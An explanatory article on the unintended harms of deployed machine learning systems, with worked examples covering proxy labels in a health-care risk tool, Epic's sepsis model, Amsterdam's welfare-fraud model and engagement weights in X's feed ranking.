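# Unintended consequences of deployed machine learning systems and how safety research frames them

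## What an unintended consequence is, and the two research fields that study it

Machine learning systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. Companies and public bodies use them to rank posts, screen patients and answer questions. Some of these systems cause harm that nobody intended, which is usually called "unintended consequences". AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study this harm, but the two fields have different histories and mostly different members.

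An invented example will help define the basic terms. A city housing office receives 400 repair requests a week but has crews for only 150. Its analysts train a model on five years of records to predict how many follow-up calls each request will bring, and the office sends crews first to the requests with the highest predictions. Complaints fall, but some tenants rarely call because they work nights, speak little of the language, or gave up on the office years ago. Their requests move down the list. In January one of these tenants, an old man whose boiler has been out for three weeks, is hospitalized with hypothermia.

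The *training objective* is the quantity that a system is trained to minimise or maximise. Here it is the average, over all past requests, of (predicted calls − actual calls)². The office cares about urgency, but its records have no column for it, so the analysts used calls instead. This makes calls a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its makers or users care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "goal misspecification" for failures that come from an imperfect proxy of this sort.

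*Deployment* is the point at which a system is put into real use. For the housing office, that was the morning it first dispatched crews by the list. From then on, researchers study the deployed system, which includes the model, the dispatchers, the shortage of crews, the phone line and the rule that crews go to the top of the list first. A *harm* is a setback to the interests of a person, group or society, such as the hypothermia in this case. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. The hazard here was present from the first morning, months before anyone fell ill.

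The model in this example works, and its predictions may be excellent. A more accurate model would rank quiet tenants lower more reliably.

Perset and Aranda (2024) distinguish harm from hazard in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards, and a hazard can lie in a system's design, its training or the setting in which people operate it. Neither definition depends on intent, and Perset and Aranda include both intentional and unintentional misuse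 under "use". This is sensible for counting harms but less help in deciding what to change, so researchers sort harms by cause for that purpose.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a widely used definition of an AI accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". The paper attributes such behaviour to people specifying the wrong objective, taking too little care over the learning process or making other implementation errors. A page later, it describes an accident more loosely, as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only an informal one, and the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". The housing model fits both definitions, but they are not equivalent, because a result can be unintended without being unexpected. Much of the later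 dispute over the word "accident" comes from this difference.

Both versions place the fault in design, which directs attention to fixing the design. The paper's five research problems are all about such fixes.

Misuse differs from an accident in that someone intends to do harm, or at least something wrong, with the system. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) gave as examples of misuse an adversary's drone swarm and authoritarian governments that use algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. Their examples of accidents include false arrests after faulty facial recognition and "unexpected racial and gender discrimination" by machine learning software. Discrimination appears on both lists. The victim may suffer the same harm in either case, and the cases differ only in whether someone intended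 it.

Arnold and Toner divide accidents further by what goes wrong. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. In an assurance failure, nobody can adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. The housing model is a specification failure. Arnold and Toner give another example of this type, a social media feed that recommends conspiracy theories because many users find them engaging.

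Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the categories of accident and misuse leave out many sources of harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system misbehaves. Their counterexample is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause a war that many of them saw as defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this *structural* risk, meaning harm that comes from the incentives and institutions around a technology, including those the technology itself has changed.

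They also offered a way to recognise structural risk. Changing a malicious person's motives or access can prevent misuse, and making an engineer more careful or competent can prevent an accident. When the risk is structural, changing any one person's behaviour barely affects it. They suggested that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to look for what set it off. If the city council grades the housing office every quarter on its number of complaints, a more careful analyst would work under the same pressure as the careless one, and might well end up predicting calls too.

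Real events tend to mix these causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although the first commentary had blamed its vision software. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors', and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident in that nobody wanted it, but a more skilled engineer under the same pressure might have done the same thing, which suggests a structural cause too. "Accident" and "structural risk" therefore work better as names for causes than as mutually exclusive categories of events.

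The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar three-way split but calls the categories malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, so what counts as a malfunction again depends largely on whose intention is considered. The analysts in the housing office got the model they intended, one that predicts calls, but their director intended a list with the most urgent repairs at the top.

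### Three senses of "unintended"

People confused "unintended" with "unexpected" before machine learning existed. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the *unanticipated* consequences of purposive action. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) recounts his three reasons why people fail to foresee such consequences: ignorance, error, and the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants the immediate result so badly that they don't consider its further effects. Later writers replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended" as if the two meant the same thing. But people often foresee consequences they don't intend, and the term "unintended consequences" now covers at least three different situations.

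The simplest case is an effect that nobody foresaw. Nobody in the housing office thought about tenants who do not call, but perhaps somebody should have. Merton's third reason covers a director so keen to reduce complaints that they never consider who does not complain.

Now suppose an analyst had estimated in a memo before launch that tenants who seldom call would wait nine days longer. The director reads it, notes that the average wait will fall by a third, and goes ahead. The longer waits are now foreseen and accepted, but they are still unintended, because nobody seeks them and the office would prefer to avoid them. Medicine depends on such decisions, as when a doctor prescribes a drug despite the nausea it causes. Whether the benefit justifies the harm should be debated, and in particular whether the people harmed are also the people who benefit.

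Parvin and Pollock complain that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to shut down this argument. They describe a conversation in which an enthusiast for "smart city" traffic control explains how it could clear a path for ambulances. A colleague raises mass surveillance, the danger of hacking a centralised system, and the long wait that patients will still face at the hospital. The enthusiast ends the discussion by replying, "There are always unintended consequences." In their view, the phrase has come to cover harms that designers can anticipate but regard as somebody else's responsibility, and it still excuses them by suggesting ignorance. The conversation is a composite of the two scholars' own encounters, so it doesn't show how often people argue this way. The logical point still holds, because effects that a critic has just listed are not unforeseen.

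In a third situation, an auditor compares waiting times with hospital admissions a year after launch and finds the pattern. The office now has a measurement instead of the guess in the memo, but it keeps the model because complaints are at a record low.

The word "unintended" fits less well here. Deployment is like a repeated decision, because the office dispatches crews by the list every morning, and since the audit it has done so with the result on file. Nobody is trying to cause the harm, so the word is still true in the narrowest sense. But people who hear it normally assume that those in charge would have acted differently had they known, and in this case those in charge do know and have not acted differently. This is harder to excuse with software than with a bridge or a dam, since the office could change its ranking rule in an afternoon.

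Leaving a known harm in place is not always wrong. Without the model, the office might go back to first come, first served, and leave more people in the cold. The audit might be mistaken. In a large organisation, the person who has read the audit often can't act on it, and a delay of a week is easier to excuse than one of two years. But the audit does change what needs explaining, from why nobody saw the problem to why the office carries on despite it.

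In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) made a version of this point in criticizing his own colleagues. The post is about risks to human survival, but its reasoning applies to any technology whose harms fall on outsiders. Krueger argued that "accident" makes a risk sound unpredictable when it was obvious and people failed to take it seriously. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he added in the discussion below the post. He also objected that "misuse" suggests someone meant to do harm. He thought most of the danger comes from somewhat selfish people who will accept a risk to everyone in exchange for a large gain to themselves.

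Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear plant failure, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible, whereas "structural" is the term that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The replies are more convincing about ordinary English usage, and Krueger granted that Shah had a good point. But Krueger's main objection, that accident and misuse do not make a good dichotomy, still holds, and Byrnes agreed with it. A harm that people knowingly accept or leave in place does not fit well under either heading.

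Courts have faced the same difficulty. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The Associated Press reported the company's appeal in July 2026 in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures, according to PBS News in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved the claims of 47 states, but it does not establish what Meta knew or wanted. The jury did find that Meta meant to keep young people on its platforms and did not care how that affected them, a state of mind that does not fit the usual categories well.

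### AI safety research and AI ethics research

AI safety research grew out of worries about machines much more capable than any that existed at the time. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the possibility that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity, and to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing this as a moral priority. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these concerns into a programme for machine learning researchers. It focuses on practical faults in current techniques and says that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. Safety researchers publish at large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, in company reports, and on web forums such as the AI Alignment Forum, where Krueger's post appeared.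 They typically ask how to give a system an objective that captures what people want, how to supervise work that is impractical to check in full, and how to work out from a model's internals why it produced a given output. In the housing office, they would probably look for a better target than calls, and for a test that could have exposed the hazard before January.

AI ethics research began with systems already in use and the people most affected by them. Roytburg and Miller trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. The field takes a *sociotechnical* view, treating a system and the people and institutions around it as one object of study. Its main venues include the FAccT conference (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and the conference on AI, Ethics and Society. Its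 researchers ask which groups bear a system's errors, who must answer for them, whether the people affected can get an explanation, and whose interests the objective represents. In the housing office, they would want to know who the quiet tenants are, who decided that a phone call is evidence of need, and how a tenant could contest a place on the list. They might add that the five years of records came from an office where some tenants had already learned that calling was useless.

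Researchers have drawn the border between the two fields in different places. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but set it aside as separate from accidents. Five years later, Arnold and Toner counted discriminatory software as an accident. Researchers still disagree about whether such everyday harms belong within safety research.

The social distance between the two communities is easier to measure. Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and 609 mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Although 51% of these authors had matched keywords from both lists at some point, this is weak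 evidence of common ground because a single stray match is enough to count. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where a good deal of safety work appears.

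## Prediction systems aimed at the wrong target or used outside their training conditions

The invented housing office trained its model on phone calls because its records had no column for urgency. Hospitals and welfare offices have similar gaps in their records when they build systems to score real people. Scores can also mislead when current cases differ from those in the training data, and staff may trust the scores too much or stop reading them. Most real failures combine several of these problems.

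### A label that stands in badly for the real target

A *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Write x for what the developer knows about a person, y for the quantity that matters, such as how ill the person will be next year, and y′ for the label in the records, on the same scale as y. The developer would like a model f that minimises the average of (f(x) − y)². Without any record of y, the developer minimises the average of (f(x) − y′)² instead. With enough data and a flexible model, the result is roughly

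f(x) ≈ E[y′ | x] = E[y | x] + E[y′ − y | x],

where E[· | x] means the average among people with characteristics x. The last term is the label-choice error. If it is the same for everyone, the ranking comes out right anyway. If it differs between kinds of people, the ranking is skewed, and more data only brings the model closer to the wrong average. Routine testing will not expose the problem, because developers usually test against y′ as well.

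Suppose a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, who are equally ill. In each group 40 people have five chronic conditions, 30 have six, 20 have seven, 10 have eight, and the rest have fewer than five. Patients in group A cost $2,000 a year per condition. Patients in group B live further away and find it harder to leave work, so they cost 30% less, or $1,400 per condition. The clinic offers extra nursing to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A patient in group A qualifies with five conditions, but a patient in group B needs eight, because seven cost only $9,800. The clinic therefore picks 100 people from group A and 10 from group B, even if every prediction is correct. The 30% gap in spending leads to a tenfold gap in the number of people selected because few patients are very ill, so a slightly higher threshold excludes most of those who would otherwise qualify.

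*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. This one uses a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

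Outside researchers can seldom examine such tools in detail, but in this case they had the inputs, the scores, the training objective and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and worse laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap.

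Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995, so the tool would have passed an audit that compared only predicted and actual costs. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that swapped White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation relies on patients' later health, which no tool can know in advance, it measures the disparity better than it forecasts what a new tool could do. In a second experiment, closer to practice, the researchers trained three new models that differed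 only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group chosen by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues regard the models' performance as similar, but this drop of about a quarter might matter to an insurer hoping to save money.

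The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to combine health with cost, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from stored data and does not show how a revised tool would perform in hospitals.

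Cost seemed a reasonable target because insurance claims record it well, the care programme exists partly to save money, and the rest of the industry used it too. But researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the company could have foreseen the harm. Police forces that predict crime from their own records have the same problem, because those records partly reflect where officers looked.

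### Conditions that differ from the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Training makes the system's average error small over one mix of cases. When the mix changes, that low average is little guarantee of accuracy, especially on cases that were rare in training.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a much-studied tool that performed worse in new hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an electronic medical records company, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

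In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have helped most. The researchers did not measure whether the model harmed any patients, and doctors were also watching for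 sepsis.

Distribution shift is only part of the explanation. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, a label problem like the one in the health-care tool. The model also drew on information that arrives too late to be useful. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults there. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time. That figure fell to 62% when the study counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so the model's apparent accuracy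 seems to have come largely from what doctors already suspected.

The pandemic brought a more obvious shift in conditions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about them. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not check the alerts' accuracy.

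Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version also performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, which the old version had not. Differences between sites remained large. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or receive far too many alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations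 were still using the original.

The new version's measured performance also depends on how researchers score its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Using only the peak score from each hospital stay, they got an AUC of 0.86. That method overstates the model's performance, partly because most patients without sepsis go home within hours and have little time to set off a false alarm. When the team judged predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Using a broadly similar method, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems where the model was tuned locally. Local tuning probably accounts for some of the difference,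 although the patients and methods differed too.

### Staff who follow the score or ignore it

Organisations often answer worries about a model's errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. The health-care study is a rare test of that safeguard. Doctors saw extra information from each patient's records and could have favoured sicker patients over those who were merely expensive. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%, so the doctors corrected very little of the error. This suggests but does not prove that they relied too much on the score, because Obermeyer and colleagues could not observe the administrative rules that also shaped enrolment.

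A nurse who has answered two dozen false sepsis alarms has good reason to doubt the next one. Hospitals often let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, triggered mutes that blocked the alerts that would have come at the right time. Their model ran without sending alerts to the wards, so they did not observe how tired or dismissive staff become.

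### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department tried harder than most to avoid such problems. It wanted a model to flag benefit applications worth investigating, so that it could investigate fewer people and find problems more often, without bias against vulnerable groups. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documents and published its analysis in 2025.

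The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender and ethnic background. It was trained on past judgments of whether an application was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted were subjective. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers had been flagging about 7% of people on benefits.

This kind of mismatch inflates scores. Suppose a model's scores are accurate probabilities when half of all cases are worth investigating, and the city then uses it where only 7% are, with nothing else changed. Amsterdam's cut-off was a score of 0.56, or odds of about 1.27 to 1 (0.56/0.44). Multiplying by the new base odds, 0.07/0.93, gives about 0.096 to 1, a true probability of roughly 9%. The real rate among applicants is unknown, so this example shows only the direction of the error.

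The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The old manual process had its own bias, mainly against women. To correct the model, the city changed the training data to give more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the opposite combinations. On the test data, most of the gap by nationality disappeared.

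From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project that November. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could have dealt with the excess investigations, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. Because the pilot had entirely replaced the manual process, there were no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

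Even a successful correction would have involved a choice. The city tried to equalise the share of each whole group that it wrongly flagged. That share is a product:

wrongly flagged / everyone = (flagged / everyone) × (wrongly flagged / flagged).

Amsterdam's original model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants for investigation, and 33.3% of those flags were mistaken, so 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged. It flagged 34.6% of Dutch applicants, and 39.6% of those flags were mistaken, so 13.7% were wrongly flagged. If the city keeps flagging one group more often, it can equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged only if flags on the other group are less reliable. Amsterdam had a reason to equalise that share, since a needless investigation can mean demands for bank statements and a home visit. But the correction also unintentionally widened the gap between full-time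 parents and other applicants.

### Do these systems work at all?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates like Amsterdam's often skip the question of whether the system works. Companies, regulators and even critics tend to assume that a deployed system does its job, and debate whether it is fair, explainable or open to abuse. The paper argues that many systems do not work. One of its examples is MIDAS, a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The paper concludes that a product has to work before people can weigh its harms and benefits, and that it should not be on the market otherwise.

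They supported this with 283 cases from between 2012 and 2021, taken from a public repository of AI controversies. The failures range from impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face, to bad engineering, breakdowns after deployment and false advertising. The collection shows that systems can fail in many ways, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail, because the researchers selected cases in which the technology had failed. The argument has since reached safety research. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted their list of failures.

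The first sepsis model strongly supports them. Hundreds of hospitals bought a warning system that, at least in Michigan, gave doctors little information beyond what they already suspected, and a simple accuracy test revealed this. The second version supports them less clearly, because it works fairly well at some hospitals and by some measures, so a buyer still has to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. The Amsterdam case supports them in part, since the model found faulty applications about as well as the old process did and led to more investigations. But the city tested its model instead of assuming it worked, and then stopped the project.

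The health-care tool is the hardest case for the argument. Raji and colleagues count it among the systems that do not work, and they are right if its job was to find the sickest patients. But it predicted costs well, and predicting them more accurately would not have helped the patients it passed over. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor's specification may be wrong for the problem at hand. If a system needs the right specification to count as working, their argument also covers the choice of objective. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that worries about misspecified objectives and loss of control are premature because such worries presume an industry whose systems reliably carry out the objectives they are given. They wrote this in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had far more capable machines in mind. Yet the health-care tool already did what its developers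 had trained it to do, and the harm came from their choice of costs as a stand-in for health needs.

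## Why ranking for engagement departs from what users want

The health-care tool used cost in place of illness because insurers record cost. Social media companies similarly can't observe whether a person was glad to have read a post, but they can record nearly everything the person did with it. Most large platforms therefore rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The program that selects and orders items for each user is a *recommender system*, and its output on a social media platform is a *feed*.

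### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, published the working code of its "For You" feed in August 2026, which makes it possible to follow one feed in unusual detail. When a user opens the app, one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts that look promising given the user's past behaviour. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code, this produces a few thousand candidates. For each one, a model makes about sixty predictions about the user, such as the probability that they will like, reply to or report the post. The system combines these predictions into a score and keeps the top 50 posts. It shows 35 of them, because safety checks after the ranking remove some.

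The combining step is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the post, a is a possible action, and wₐ is its weight. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights.

Suppose a calm post has a 0.10 probability of a like from some user and a 0.01 probability of a reply. An angry post has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.06. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the scores are

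calm: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
angry: 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65.

Suppose a ranking system predicts that a user is as likely to reply to an angry post as to like a calm one. If the system gives a reply more weight than a like, it ranks the angry post first, even if the user would rate the calm one higher when asked. This can happen even if every prediction is correct, because the ranking also depends on the weights.

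X then adjusts the scores. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, so that one prolific account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. A final step separates posts that are too similar. These rules add variety but don't account for what the user thought of a post.

### Weights that platforms have used

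Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", which gave higher priority to posts with long comments. The company presented this as a way to make conversations healthier. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, recount a Wall Street Journal investigation that found internal reports confirming that the change had instead increased toxicity and divisiveness. They suggest that long comments may not have been correlated with hostile content while Facebook was developing the metric, and that the correlation grew once people responded to the new ranking. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained in an email of pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

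Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it a standard engagement-prediction algorithm like those most major platforms use. The formula gave a high weight to the predicted probability of negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet "not interested". CSMaP, a New York University research centre, wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the release appeared to be a heavily redacted and incomplete part of the ranking code. Platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated its file by the time Narayanan wrote.

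In January 2026, X released a newer version of its timeline algorithm, and its owner, Elon Musk, conceded, "We know this algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements" (heise online, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). The August release added the weights, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The main ones are below.

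| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights in X's code multiply the probability that a given viewer will take each action. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct readers who had concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes.

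X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, as in the example above. With these weights, the calm post scores 0.10 and the angry one 0.325. A predicted 0.52% chance that the user will press "not interested" on the angry post would cancel its lead. Negative feedback can therefore correct the ranking, but only if people give it, and someone absorbed in an argument may never press the button.

Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said outsiders can run parts of the ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Slashdot commenters objected that nobody outside the company can confirm that the live feed uses the published code. The weights may also have changed since. In October 2026 Musk announced two changes to the ranking, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts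 and replies.

Research on X suggests that the mismatch in the example is common. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, including humility and hedonism. They then compared each person's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts that person had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that agreed with them. Some people want to read views they reject, so this doesn't quite prove that users got what they didn't want. But it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that users who reply to a post want more posts like it.

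### When impulse and judgement differ

The obvious explanation is money, since people who stay longer see more advertisements. Szymielewicz (2024) puts most of the blame on this incentive in the policy brief *Safe by Default*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. In their model, a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still make them worse off, because it infers what they want from what they do.

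"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares the platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, assuming the guest enjoyed them. But the guest may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The user goes through a stream of posts one at a time. Each post is worth v̄ on average to the considered self while that self is still interested, and after each post it remains interested with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, a post hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Once the considered self has had enough, the user can leave only when a post fails to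 hook. The expected number of posts viewed, T, and the expected benefit to the considered self, S, are then

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time when the considered self is still interested, and the second covers the overrun. If E[S] would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. If nothing hooks the impulsive self (p = 0), the user views 10 posts and gains 10 units of benefit. If the company makes its content more compulsive, raising p to 0.9, the user views 19 posts but gains only 1 unit. If it instead keeps p at 0 and finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, raising q to about 0.947, the user also views 19 posts but gains 19 units. A company that measures only session length can't tell these two changes apart.

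Raising p further increases viewing to 20 posts, where the user's benefit is zero. If p rises any higher, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only p, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. They think this may be why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts without warning.

More compulsive content can benefit users if it is also more enjoyable. For example, if v̄ rises steadily from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's benefit rises to 11 units at p = 0.5 and then falls. Engagement is a good guide until p reaches 0.5, but the platform cannot tell from session length when p has passed that point.

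The model assumes that posts are independent draws from an unchanging mix, that the user can correctly estimate whether a visit will be worthwhile, and that what the considered self wants is what the user really wants. The last assumption is open to dispute, since a person can enjoy an hour of silly videos and disapprove of it only afterwards. The assumption about quitting may make the model too optimistic. It implies that no platform can leave its users worse off on average than if they had stayed away, but people who regret the time they spend on an app may stay because their friends are there.

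### When the objective leaves something out

A feed can also harm people other than the one scrolling, or damage things that don't show up in any one user's clicks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system optimises only some of the things people value. Its result applies to any such system, and its worked example is content recommendation.

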